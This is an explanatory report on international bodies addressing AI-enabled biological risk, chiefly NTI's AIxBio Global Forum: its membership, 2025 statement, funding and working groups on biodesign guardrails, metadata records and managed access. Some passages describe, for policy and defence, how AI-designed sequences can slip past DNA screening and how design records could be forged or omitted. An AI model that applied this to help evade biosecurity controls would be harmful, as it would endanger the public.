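# International bodies on AI-enabled biological risk: who sits on them, how they are organised and what they produce

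## The risk, and what an international body can do about it

AI-enabled biological risk is the chance that artificial intelligence tools help someone cause serious harm, deliberately or accidentally, with a biological agent such as a virus or toxin. Specialists often use "AIxBio" for the wider overlap between AI and the life sciences, most of which is ordinary work on products such as medicines and vaccines. No single international authority governs the risk. The Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans biological weapons, dates from the 1970s and has no inspectorate. RAND, an American policy research organisation, judged in *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* that prohibitions from that era are poorly suited to the problems AI now raises.

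The smaller bodies that have formed in response to this gap include an invitation-only forum, several expert panels, a foundation that works on standards, an association of AI companies, a network of government institutes and unofficial talks between rival states. Few of them can require anyone to act, so their influence depends heavily on who sits on them and who is willing to use what they produce.

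### Two kinds of AI tool

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on enormous quantities of text and respond in words. Many now also work as agents, carrying out long tasks with the help of other software. In biology, the worry is that such a model could tutor someone who lacks training by explaining the literature, helping to plan the work and suggesting why an experiment failed.

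Biodesign tools are trained on biological data instead of prose. They predict or design proteins, genomes and other biological parts, and a layperson could do little with their output. The worry with these tools is that people who already have some skill could use them to make something that nature has not produced.

In a RAND podcast (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra divided the dangers into three kinds. "Uplift" is help that lowers the barriers to getting a biological weapon, "circumvention" is help in evading controls on materials, and "novelty" is the design of agents that do not exist in nature. Language models mainly raise concerns about uplift, and biodesign tools about novelty. Both raise concerns about circumvention. Companies that make DNA to order often screen requests for similarity to known dangerous sequences. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and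 Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) warn that AI can produce sequences that keep a harmful function but no longer resemble the known ones.

The two kinds of tool are becoming less distinct. Biodesign tools have usually required expert users, which has been a barrier to misuse. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents could stand in for the expert. Seven leading models answered questions about which tool suits which job, and many scored around 80%. Scores fell when the question was set in a realistic research scenario. The agents could also run two biodesign tools on simple tasks, though not reliably.

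Language models and biodesign tools differ in who makes and controls them, which affects how they can be governed. A handful of large companies make the strongest language models, and a company that runs a model on its own computers can filter requests or cut off a user. Many laboratories make biodesign tools, often releasing them as free downloads, and they have little control over a tool once someone has a copy. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Of those the surveyors classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. According to the think tank BISI's summary of the expert-written *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which has the same title, only 3% of 375 biological AI tools in another survey had any safeguards. Some language models are also free to download, so the difference is one of degree.

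### Findings from 2025 and 2026

On 6 August 2026 the journal *Science* published an experiment in which an AI model wrote whole virus genomes. The viruses were bacteriophages, or phages, which infect bacteria and do not harm people. According to Stanford's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026), Brian Hie, Samuel King and colleagues used Evo 2, a model that generates DNA sequences, to propose thousands of variations on one small, well-studied phage. They built and tested nearly 300, of which 16 killed the target bacterium and a few did better than the natural phage.

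Independent scientists interpreted the result differently in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*. Patrick Cai of the University of Manchester saw it as a sign that such models are beginning to learn the design principles behind evolution. Jordi García Ojalvo of Pompeu Fabra University thought the danger was smaller than that from ordinary language models, because every design has to be tested in a laboratory and few work. Simon Jackson of Waikato University added that half of the working phages had picked up mutations, which suggests that natural evolution was partly responsible for their success. The low yield is an obstacle for now, but it comes from early models and may not last. Designing a phage is also very different from designing a human pathogen, and Chan and colleagues found no published case of AI designing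 a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory.

The best public evidence on language models comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

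The trial found no measurable benefit from AI, but so few people finished that it could easily have missed a moderate one. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

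Results differ for work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to language models answered over 17% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten 94% of expert virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own fields, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

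Extensive book knowledge may have helped so little in the lab because the work also requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire only by doing it. Another possible explanation is that the models of the time gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the trial's transcripts with colleagues and found consequential errors that 2026 models no longer make. They expect later trials to show more uplift. The models in the trial are now well over a year old, so its result offers little reassurance about today's models.

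This evidence does not show that a catastrophe is close. Guerra told Axios, for *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), that most of the dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed. But the trend is upwards, and BISI notes that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give a novice meaningful help.

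### Why the problem crosses borders

Infectious diseases can spread across borders, so a country with strict rules at home is still exposed to an accident or attack that begins elsewhere. COVID-19 has caused about 7 million confirmed deaths, and the 1918 influenza killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people, as Guerra pointed out.

The means of causing harm also cross borders. Anyone can download the AI model Evo 2. If one DNA supplier turns a customer away, the customer can try a supplier in another country, and a laboratory abroad can do part of the work under contract.

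A release decision in one country can also influence decisions in others. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that the American developer ran before releasing its Beam model. The trial tested whether Beam gave a novice more help in planning to reconstruct a dangerous virus than Kimi K3, a Chinese model, already did. The comparison is reasonable, since a model that adds nothing to what people can already get adds little risk. But it also means that the least careful release anywhere can become the standard for everyone else, and no developer or government can correct that alone.

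### Who knows what

Four groups hold parts of the picture.

AI developers know what their models can do before the public sees them, and what they can do without filters. Outsiders often cannot find this out. When Lee and colleagues put riskier questions to the leading commercial models, refusals and filters blocked many of the answers. This blocking improves safety but makes it harder to measure what the models can do.

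Biosecurity specialists know which capabilities matter, and they disagree with developers about how far those capabilities have already spread. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that David Relman of Stanford, who had tested a chatbot for its maker, found the safeguards added afterwards insufficient. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the chatbots' answers reflect public information and do not enable real harm. Both sides have a point, because a fact may be public and still be hard for a novice to find, judge and combine with others.

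Bench scientists know what goes wrong when a plan is carried out in the laboratory. Reflection's trial involved no laboratory work, so, as the company acknowledges, it could not measure hands-on skill or show whether the plans would succeed.

Officials, for their part, have access to intelligence about who might want a biological weapon, and they alone can turn a recommendation into law.

Who sits on a body affects what it concludes as well as how sound the conclusion is. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on openly released AI models, contrasts expert communities that frame the threat in different ways. The US National Academies found that biodesign tools could not, on their own, produce a pandemic pathogen. That finding supports continued monitoring, while other framings support early prevention. A body drawn from one community is likely to reach the conclusion that community already favours.

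### Information hazards

An information hazard is true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. Every organisation in this field faces this problem, because the evidence needed to assess a risk would often increase that risk if it spread. A list of the weak points in DNA screening helps the people who run the screening, but it also helps anyone trying to evade it. A capability evaluation, which tests how well an AI system performs specified tasks, can show a malicious user which model to choose.

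However, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that too much secrecy can obstruct international cooperation, preparation for epidemics and independent safety research. A government can hardly act on a warning if it is not allowed to see the evidence behind it.

International bodies can limit the spread of sensitive information by publishing conclusions without methods, or by circulating the full version to a short list of readers. Many meet under the Chatham House Rule, which protects speakers by forbidding participants to reveal who said what. Participants may still use what they hear, so the rule does not contain the information.

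### What a body can do

An international body can take on six broad tasks, which ask more of other people as the table goes down.

| Task | What the body produces | Who must then act |
|---|---|---|
| Shared risk assessment | A common account of what AI tools can do and how serious the danger is | Governments and developers willing to rely on it |
| Technical guidance | Recommended practice, for example on testing a model or limiting access to a tool | Developers, laboratories and research funders |
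| Standards | Precise requirements that a product or procedure either meets or fails | Firms that adopt them, and customers or governments that insist on them |
| Advice to treaty members | Reports to a treaty's states parties, the countries bound by it | The states parties, acting together or singly |
| Binding rules | Legal duties | Governments that accept and enforce them |
| Checking compliance | Inspections, audits and findings of breach | Those under inspection, and whoever can penalise them |

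Most existing bodies do only the first four, and the pattern extends beyond biology. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, listed more functions for AI in general, from safety research to the control of inputs, and found that existing institutions performed only some of them.

Binding rules need the consent of states that distrust one another. Checking compliance is even harder, because the equipment and materials for a weapon largely overlap with those for ordinary research, and a biodesign tool is a file that anyone can copy. The European Union is a partial exception because its AI Act places legal duties on developers, which the European Commission has had powers to enforce since August 2026. BISI is unsure whether the Act can close the gap between models' capabilities and what safeguards can stop.

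A single agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency therefore seems unlikely soon. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of comparisons between AI and nuclear governance, raises the prospect of a "regime complex", a patchwork of overlapping institutions, and biology already has one.

### Seven questions to ask of any body

Two bodies with the same task can work very differently. These questions bring out how:

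1. Who convenes it? The convener usually finds the money and shapes the agenda.
2. Who sits on it? A body may draw on several sectors or only one.
3. Who chooses the members, and do they speak for anyone? People who serve in a personal capacity, as individual experts, can contradict their governments or employers. They cannot commit them to anything.
4. How does it decide? Under consensus a text passes only if no member objects, which gives the most reluctant member a great deal of power.
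5. How does it handle hazardous information?
6. What does it issue?
7. Who must act for that to matter?

In October 2026 the British government announced a national body, the AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly as computing and access to models. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) describes it as part of a wider British strategy of founding institutions outside existing departments to study and use AI. The government's text, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, describes the lab as an independent non-profit organisation with a scientific advisory committee. It will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster.

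Like several international bodies, the lab brings together companies, scientists and officials, and it plans to work with partners abroad. But one government convened it and set its mission, and the announced plan gives other states no part in running it. Its main product will be working technology, which British health and defence agencies can use without waiting for other countries to agree.

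## The AIxBio Global Forum: officials, developers and scientists in one invited group

The AIxBio Global Forum began as a private initiative. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, convenes it and invites the participants, who include AI developers, biosecurity specialists, life scientists and policymakers. The former senator Sam Nunn and the media owner Ted Turner founded NTI in 2001, and it works on nuclear and biological dangers. The forum has no legal powers and no member states. It tries to build a common understanding of AI-enabled biological risk and to produce guidance that companies and governments will choose to follow.

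### From a recommendation to a first meeting

The idea for the forum dates from October 2023, when *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2023), a report for NTI, proposed an international "AI-Bio Forum". The report drew on interviews with more than 30 specialists, and the forum was the first of its six recommendations. The timing helped, as *Nuclear Threat Initiative says urgent steps needed to manage AI dangers* (Harley) covered the proposal in the week that the British government held its AI summit at Bletchley Park.

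A few of the specialists wanted a formal AI safety agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, while others thought that AI changes too fast and affects too many sectors for that kind of central oversight. The proposed forum did not require this disagreement to be settled. It would meet regularly, look out for new risks and share good practice on guardrails, which are measures that limit what an AI model will do or who can use it. It would also need a plan for handling hazardous and confidential information. Carter and colleagues said that the recommendations were their own, so the proposal does not represent a consensus among the people they interviewed.

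Their interviews did give a good reason to include several sectors in one body. A few interviewees suspected that government rules on guardrails might suit the big language-model companies commercially. The academics and small firms that make biodesign tools would probably find the same rules a burden. A body that included only one of these groups would not hear the other's view.

NTI held a planning meeting for the forum on 11 January 2024. It argued for going ahead on the grounds that no international body could coordinate the scattered efforts already under way. The forum held its inaugural meeting online on 10 and 11 April, with more than 25 participants. The companies NTI named were Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the countries were China, India, Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. Multilateral institutions, which NTI did not identify, also sent representatives.

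Those present discussed what the forum should cover and how to organise it. They wanted to involve countries that have no advanced AI of their own. One participant said that a country must invest to enjoy the benefits of AI, "but the risks will come for free". Two technical working groups started work in autumn 2024, and the forum met again that December. NTI's *2024 Impact Report* (2025) also lists participants from Europe and South America at the two meetings.

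### Seven organisations compared

In July 2024, between those meetings, NTI published *AIxBio Global Forum Structure and Goals*, a white paper on how to set up the forum. The paper starts from four requirements: the forum should have international reach, contain technical expertise, move quickly and be able to deal with governments and other international organisations. NTI then looked at how seven existing organisations were structured.

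| Organisation | What it is | Strength, in NTI's view | Weakness, in NTI's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Partnership on AI | A group of governments with a secretariat at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries | Members from around the world, with technical and social expertise | Develops no standards or tools and does not put its recommendations into practice |
| Partnership on AI | A non-profit whose members are companies and other non-profits | Research and guidance for businesses that use AI | No standards or tools so far, and no governments |
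| Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) | A foundation that spends public and private money on vaccine research | Prepares for future risks and supports new technology | Shapes markets instead of developing standards or tools |
| World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS) | A non-governmental membership organisation | Supports people who work with nuclear materials | Sets no standards and funds no research |
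| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | A United Nations agency | Represents states and produces technical standards | Takes more than two years to develop a standard |
| International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) | An independent foundation that works with industry and governments | Develops tools and tries to strengthen standards | May have limited reach without official ties to the UN |
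| World Economic Forum (WEF) | A non-profit that brings business and political leaders together | Cooperation between the public and private sectors | Sets no standards and develops no tools |

By this account, only ICAO and IBBIS do much work on standards. ICAO has the authority of the United Nations but is slow, while IBBIS is faster but has no official standing. No organisation in the table has both speed and the formal backing of governments, which is roughly what the forum would need.

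For the short term, NTI recommended following the example of IBBIS and the World Economic Forum. IBBIS was a model for organising technical work, with expert groups assigned to specific projects and a board and advisory group meant to balance regional representation against speed. The World Economic Forum was a model for earning the trust of industry and the public sector, by giving both a place in its governing structure. It is a slightly odd choice, since NTI marks it down in its own table for producing neither standards nor tools. NTI evidently valued its ability to get powerful people to attend, but there is little evidence of that ability beyond the two organisations' own marketing and the World Economic Forum's reputation.

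NTI also had a stake in the comparison, because it founded two of the seven, WINS in 2008 and IBBIS in 2022. It describes its general strategy as starting organisations, nurturing them and then letting them go. Having founded these two probably made NTI's account of them better informed, and may also have made it more favourable.

NTI proposed that the forum should become an independent non-profit, be open about its finances and protect its scientific advice from political pressure. It gave much less detail on procedure. Working group members would be chosen for their interest and ability to contribute, but NTI gave no rule for choosing the forum's own members or for settling disagreements between them. It left the handling of information hazards to be worked out at early meetings. It expected particular difficulty with guardrails, because companies may regard the details as trade secrets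 and malicious users may find them helpful.

### The aviation model

NTI thought the forum would eventually have to change to last and gain international influence. One option was to move it into a UN agency or another body that sets international standards. NTI examined the example of ICAO most closely, which writes the common rules that allow an aircraft from one country to fly safely into another.

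ICAO is based on the Chicago Convention of 1944, a treaty that sets out general principles. All 193 countries that have joined the treaty may take part in the assembly. Because the assembly is too large to meet continuously, a smaller council of elected states makes decisions between sessions. The council includes states "of chief importance" in air transport and others that contribute heavily to it. The treaty also reserves places for states from regions that would otherwise not be represented.

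The council chooses which technical problems to work on. Independent experts do the work, and member states and industry send observers. A proposed standard then goes through several stages of review by technical and non-technical bodies. The process takes about two years on average. ICAO also carries out audits and helps countries build the capacity to meet its standards, so it does several things that most bodies in this field do not.

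This structure is attractive for AI and biology because an assembly would give a say to countries that build no advanced AI but would suffer in a pandemic. A council could give more weight to the few countries where most of the development takes place, without giving them full control. Independent experts would draft a standard, for example on how to test a biodesign tool before release, with developers observing, and governments would adopt it.

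NTI thought two years was probably too slow for AI and hoped someone could design a quicker version. Later developments support that view. Experts who began drafting in July 2024, when the paper appeared, would have started before OpenAI released o3, the model that outscored most expert virologists on written troubleshooting questions. They would have finished in about July 2026, a month before *Science* published the experiment with AI-written phage genomes.

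Other features of the aviation model may be harder to copy than its speed. NTI acknowledged that the AI industry lacks aviation's clear boundaries, which makes it difficult to decide who should represent developers. Airlines also have a strong incentive to meet standards, because they have to satisfy the authorities in any country where they want to land. A biodesign tool can reach users in every country as a free download, so a standard for such tools would need another source of pressure. Research funders and scientific journals could provide it by requiring safeguards before they fund or publish a tool. Carter and colleagues suggested in 2023 that both consider this.

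The forum's remaining options did not depend on the United Nations. It could stay independent, which would keep it agile and focused on biology but might limit its influence on international norms. NTI made this option conditional on the forum showing that it could develop measures that reduce risk and that the people who matter were adopting them. Alternatively, the forum could join an AI organisation such as the Partnership on AI. That would give it an existing network of companies and specialists, but the network would have no explicit focus on biosecurity and would lack the standing of a UN agency.

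NTI thought countries were unlikely to agree on a new UN body in the political climate of 2024, and it leaned towards an independent forum supported by a gradually growing "coalition of the willing" among states. This was realistic, but independence leaves the forum without any authority of its own, so its influence will depend entirely on who its members are and how good its work is.

### Who the members are

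NTI's web page *AIxBio Global Forum* reports more than 25 members and names 19 who wished to make their participation public. The table below sorts these 19 by the organisation listed beside each name.

| Type of organisation | Organisations | Members |
|---|---|---|
| University or academic research centre | National University of Singapore; Applied Science University, Jordan; Indian Institute of Science; Redeemer's University, Nigeria; Tianjin University | 5 |
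| Think tank, policy group or other non-profit | RAND; United Services Institution of India; Concordia AI; Tech Governance Project; Global Emerging Pathogens Treatment Consortium | 5 |
| International foundation | CEPI; IBBIS | 2 |
| AI developer | Google DeepMind | 1 |
| DNA manufacturer | Twist Bioscience | 1 |
| Consultancy | ArgIQ | 1 |
| Philanthropic fund | Sentinel Bio | 1 |
| Public research funder | Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), United Kingdom | 1 |
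| None given | | 2 |

More than half of the people on the list are academics or come from non-profits. Only one works for an AI developer. No one is listed with a ministry, a regulator or a public health agency. The closest to a serving official is Nicole Wheeler of ARIA, a public agency that funds research but does not make policy. Lieutenant General Ravi Panwar is listed with an Indian think tank, not the army.

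The geographical spread is much better. Going by where each organisation has its headquarters, and leaving out the two people without an affiliation, five members come from South and East Asia, four from Europe, three from Africa, three from North America, and one each from the Middle East and Latin America. That puts ten of the 17 outside Europe and North America, which is unusual in a field led, as NTI complained in 2024, by a handful of mostly Western countries. But none of the organisations has its headquarters in Russia or in the European Union, even though the EU has gone further than most governments in placing legal duties on AI developers.

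The list also overlaps with NTI's existing network. Wheeler co-wrote the 2023 report that proposed the forum, and James Diggans of Twist Bioscience and Ryan Ritterson commented on it before publication. Piers Millett represents IBBIS, which NTI created. Andrew Hebbeler works for CEPI, with which NTI launched the Bio Funders Compact, an agreement among research funders to consider biosecurity when awarding grants. NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact to Integrate Biosecurity into Life Science Research Funding* names Claire Qureshi's Sentinel Bio as a founding signatory. Sella Nevo of RAND and Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, have each convened meetings or groups with NTI. These eight people make up over 40% of the named members. The forum is therefore less likely to hear from someone who thinks that NTI has misjudged the risk, although any convener starts with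 people it knows, and many of them are leading specialists.

The list has a serious limitation as evidence because it includes only members who volunteered to be named. If the forum has more than 25 members, at least seven are missing. Officials may well be over-represented among them, since they often need permission to be named publicly. Depending on how many of the unnamed members are officials, the published information is consistent with officials making up anywhere from almost none of the forum to more than a quarter of it.

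Companies may be missing for similar reasons. Anthropic took part in the 2024 meetings, yet no Anthropic employee appears on the list. The list does not show who attends regularly, who speaks for an employer or who influences the results. It shows that the forum has drawn in respected specialists from many parts of the world, but not that governments and developers take part in large numbers.

### The 2025 statement

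The AIxBio Global Forum's most visible product is its *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (2025), a short public text on AI-enabled biological risk that appeared in July. Forty people signed it, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, the geneticist George Church of Harvard and Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand. Steph Guerra and David Relman, whose views on AI and biological weapons appear earlier, also signed. NTI's later online version has 43 names, including Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

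The signatories warned that AI could make it easier for malicious people to cause harm with biology, increase the harm they could do, and weaken defences such as disease surveillance and DNA screening. These are close to the three dangers that Guerra called uplift, novelty and circumvention. They also singled out AI agents that can plan and interpret experiments. They said AI-assisted design of pathogens worse than those in nature might be feasible "within the next few years" without better guardrails, though they acknowledged that the timing was uncertain.

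The text gives no references or probabilities, so readers have to take much of it on the signatories' authority. Later evidence was mixed. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gave little support to the worry about novices, at least with mid-2025 models. The phage experiment gave more support to the concern about whole genomes, which the signatories had said future models might design.

The signatories ended by calling on national governments, industry, academia, philanthropy and civil society to work together on "governance mechanisms, technical guardrails, and other approaches". They proposed no particular law or test, set no deadline and gave no group a task of its own.

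NTI made more specific requests in the accompanying announcement, *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*. It wanted governments and private funders to pay for research into guardrails for biological AI tools. It wanted life science funders to reward responsible development, consider biosafety and biosecurity when awarding grants, and work with the Bio Funders Compact. It also wanted governments to promote good practices, once they existed, through guidelines, regulation and financial incentives. These recommendations are NTI's and do not appear in the text that the 40 people signed, so it would be a mistake to quote them as the view of Bengio or Clark.

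According to a note below the statement, affiliations serve only to identify the signatories and "do not imply institutional endorsement". Anjali Gopal's signature therefore does not commit Anthropic, where she works, to anything, nor does Judith Chukwuebinim Okolo's commit Nigeria's National Biotechnology Research and Development Agency. Okolo is one of the very few signatories employed by a government body. Disclaimers like this are common. They let people sign quickly, without asking a legal department or a minister, but they also mean that nobody can later hold the signatories' employers to the text.

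Thirteen of the forum's 19 named members signed the statement. Conor Griffin of Google DeepMind, the only AI developer among the 19, did not, and neither did Nevo. They may have had reasons other than disagreement, such as an employer's policy, but the missing signatures make the statement weak evidence of what the forum as a whole thinks. At least 20 of the original 40 signatories were not named members, and NTI says that signatories "joined" the forum in issuing the statement.

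### Weighty and actionable?

The forum's small working groups prepare material and pass it to the full membership for discussion. NTI says this structure "ensures" that the forum's recommendations carry "the full weight of international consideration" while remaining focused and actionable.

The 2025 statement partly supports the first half of the claim. American, Chinese, Indian and Nigerian specialists signed the same description of the danger at a time when their governments agree on little about AI. That could help a diplomat show that the concern is not only Western. But the statement is international only in the sense that its signatories come from many countries. Their signatures do not oblige their governments to accept it and, because of the disclaimer, do not imply their employers' support either.

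The statement has broad support, but an official who wanted to act on it would not know what to do first. Clearer recommendations appear in NTI's announcement, which was issued in NTI's name alone. This split may be hard to avoid, because each specific demand gives somebody a reason not to sign. The aviation system deals with the same problem through two years of negotiation followed by a council decision. The forum has published no equivalent procedure.

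A fairer test may be whether important organisations adopt what the forum develops, a condition NTI set in 2024. NTI's *2025 Impact Report* (2026) credits the statement with drawing global attention to the risks, and records that NTI presented it at a working group meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention in August 2025. The report's account of the forum mentions no government that changed a rule or company that changed a safeguard as a result. A year is a short time to expect either, and such influence is hard to trace.

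There are some signs that the forum could reach officials. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, NTI and RAND brought together policymakers, developers and staff of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced models. NTI reported that the institutes' experts saw value in working with outside specialists on a research agenda, and that participants discussed joining the forum as one way to do this. That discussion doesn't commit the institutes to taking part, but their staff are probably the officials best able to use technical advice on AI and biology.

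The forum's more recent work is narrower and may prove more useful. In 2026 NTI and Concordia AI set up a working group on how to compare capability evaluations from different countries, and NTI expects it to publish voluntary conventions for reporting results. Outsiders could see whether a company followed these conventions, which would make the forum's influence much easier to judge than it is from a general call to action.

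### Who pays, and who is in charge

The 2024 paper proposed that philanthropies or governments could fund the forum, and that whoever led it should protect it from undue influence by any single organisation or government. So far the known money has gone to NTI or to NTI | bio, its biosecurity programme, which runs the forum. The largest identifiable sum predates the forum. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, recommended $7,831,500 over three years, or about $2.6 million a year, for NTI's work on catastrophic biological risks, including safer gene synthesis and stronger international action against biological weapons.

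NTI lists Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, among its main supporters for 2025, along with the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, the Andrew Carnegie Foundation and the donors Ray and Meredith Rothrock. For 2024 it also thanked the Gates Foundation, Giving What We Can and Ploughshares. These gifts show little about the forum's budget, because NTI also runs large nuclear programmes. It is also unclear who originally paid for the report that first proposed the forum, because the funding came through Fidelity Charitable, which passes on other people's donations.

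OpenAI joined the list of funders in August 2026, when its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 projects, including a study by NTI | bio of how to share information about AI-enabled biological risk across borders. NTI will examine whether the law allows organisations in different countries to exchange sensitive information about AI capabilities, risks and safeguards, and will then design a basic system for doing so. The grant is for this project and does not mention the forum, but the project addresses a problem NTI identified in 2024, when it warned that developers might be unable to share details of their guardrails. Hayley Severance of NTI told Scientific American that developers and biosecurity experts need to know the limits on what they can discuss (*OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons*).

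The amount is probably modest. OpenAI is dividing $1 million in cash among the 14 projects, an average of about $71,000, and offering up to another $1 million in credits for using its models. Scientific American could not establish NTI's share. A cash share near the average would be a small fraction of what Open Philanthropy gave in a single year and would not give OpenAI much leverage. It could still look like a conflict of interest, because NTI convenes a body that is supposed to advise on safeguards for AI models and now takes money from a company whose models need them. If developers' contributions grow, the forum will need the published accounts and formal protections that NTI recommended for it in 2024.

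The forum was to gain those protections when it became independent. In July 2024 NTI set a goal of making it a separate entity with its own staff "in the next 2 to 3 years", which means between July 2026 and July 2027. This had not happened by August 2026, though most of that period remained. NTI still presented the forum as one of its own projects, and NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) tells people who want to join to contact an NTI employee, who arranges a call to decide whether they are suitable. Concordia AI now convenes that one group with NTI, a small step away from sole control by NTI.

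NTI's record suggests that the goal is achievable but that the schedule was ambitious. IBBIS went from creation in 2022 to an independent foundation in Geneva by 2024. NTI ran the Cyber-Nuclear Forum, a meeting place for people who protect nuclear facilities from hackers, for five years from 2019 and then handed it to WINS, so it never became a separate organisation. The AIxBio Global Forum could become independent or be handed to an existing organisation. Until then, NTI raises the money and decides whom to invite.

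## How the forum's technical working groups prepare guidance

The AIxBio Global Forum's full membership meets only occasionally, so its technical working groups do most of the detailed work. NTI started two of these groups in autumn 2024 and a third in August 2026.

### The rules of 2024

Under the rules in NTI's July 2024 white paper, each group would exist for a limited time and would begin by stating its goals and how it planned to reach them. International experts would help choose the topics, and the forum would keep a roadmap showing how each group's priorities fitted into a wider research agenda. Members would join because they were interested and had something to contribute, and NTI reserved no seats for particular countries or sectors. The results would go to the plenary, the forum's full membership, for discussion.

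NTI also wanted the groups to propose measures that people in very different places would realistically adopt. Choosing members for technical ability does not guarantee this, because the leading experts on a given safeguard often work at the best-equipped institutions.

Before the groups first met, NTI wrote a discussion paper on the research agenda, and experts developed the agenda further at a meeting in Cambridge, England, in early June 2024. NTI had therefore already shaped many of the questions.

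The time limit has turned out to be loose. NTI still describes both 2024 groups as current on the forum's web page, and one was reviewing draft reports well over a year after its first meeting.

### Two meetings in autumn 2024

The Working Group on Guardrails for Biodesign Tools met online on 25 September 2024. The Working Group on Horizon Scanning, Risk Assessment, and Evaluations followed on 17 October. (Horizon scanning is a systematic search for developments that may soon become important.) NTI counted more than 50 experts across the two sessions, from large AI companies, universities and biosecurity organisations. The forum reports about half that many members, so many of the experts probably came from outside it.

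The September meeting produced two recommendations. One was to capture metadata from biodesign tools showing how a user arrived at a design, so that DNA companies could better judge what the user intended. The other was to improve screening of the tools' inputs and outputs. Existing methods look for similarity to known pathogens and toxins, and the group wanted research into judging whether a protein is harmful from its structure or predicted function.

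The October recommendations were more general. The participants wanted reliable ways to spot technical advances that might change the risk and standardised evaluations of AI models, including some by third parties. They also wanted a high-level account of the dangers, which the forum's 2025 statement arguably provided.

One participant thought the group's strength was its expertise in fields related to AI, such as DNA screening and laboratory automation. The participant cited arguments that AI will pose much greater risks once those fields have advanced too.

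### A record to accompany each DNA order

The recommendation on metadata can be followed through to a product. NTI noted that a project was already under way when the working group met, so the idea did not start with the group. *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, November 2024), which drew on interviews with more than 20 specialists and on meetings held that June, also includes the idea. The group seems to have reviewed and supported it.

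The resulting paper, Lattice Automation and NTI's *A Proposal for Biodesign Metadata Exchange for Use in Biosecurity*, came out in August 2025. It describes a standard format for the record and free software for creating and reading it. Lattice Automation makes software for biological design.

Nature contains roughly 10¹² distinct proteins, but the number of possible proteins 200 amino acids long is 20²⁰⁰, or about 10²⁶⁰. Most would do nothing useful, but a design tool can produce working sequences that resemble nothing in a screening database. NTI's *Improving Biosecurity through Metadata Capture* explains that a DNA company receiving such an order must either question the customer, which takes time and money, or fill the order without knowing what the sequence is for.

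Under the proposal, a DNA order would come with a record of how the sequence was designed. Suppose a scientist uses one tool to design a new DNA sequence and a second to adjust it so that cells can read it more efficiently. The record would list the starting and final sequences, both tools and their settings, who made each change and when, and the results of any safety checks. The DNA company could then compare the record with the customer's stated purpose.

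Lattice Automation and NTI assume that nobody has tampered with the software that writes or reads the record. However, a malicious customer could use a tool that keeps no record or try to forge one. Carter and colleagues had suggested signing the record cryptographically, which would make forgery harder. But a missing record will look suspicious only once most honest customers send one, so the standard offers limited protection until many toolmakers adopt it.

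Lattice Automation and NTI called their proposed standard a starting point for a larger discussion. They thanked people from the DNA company Twist Bioscience, the protein design company Cradle and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but did not mention the working group. In February 2026 Jaime Yassif, a co-author of the 2024 report, listed the standard among the safeguards NTI had developed. Neither the proposal nor Yassif's account names a company that uses the standard.

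### A framework for managed access

The September group also discussed managed access, which means giving different users different levels of access to a tool according to the risk. The main reason for it is that a developer cannot take back a biodesign tool once it is released in full, and a skilled user can remove any built-in safeguards.

Developers could instead remove dangerous material from the training data, but many of the experts whom Carter and colleagues consulted doubted that this would work well. A model may generalise to material it was not trained on. When the developers of OpenFold, a protein structure model, left whole groups of protein shapes out of its training data, its performance on those shapes fell only slightly.

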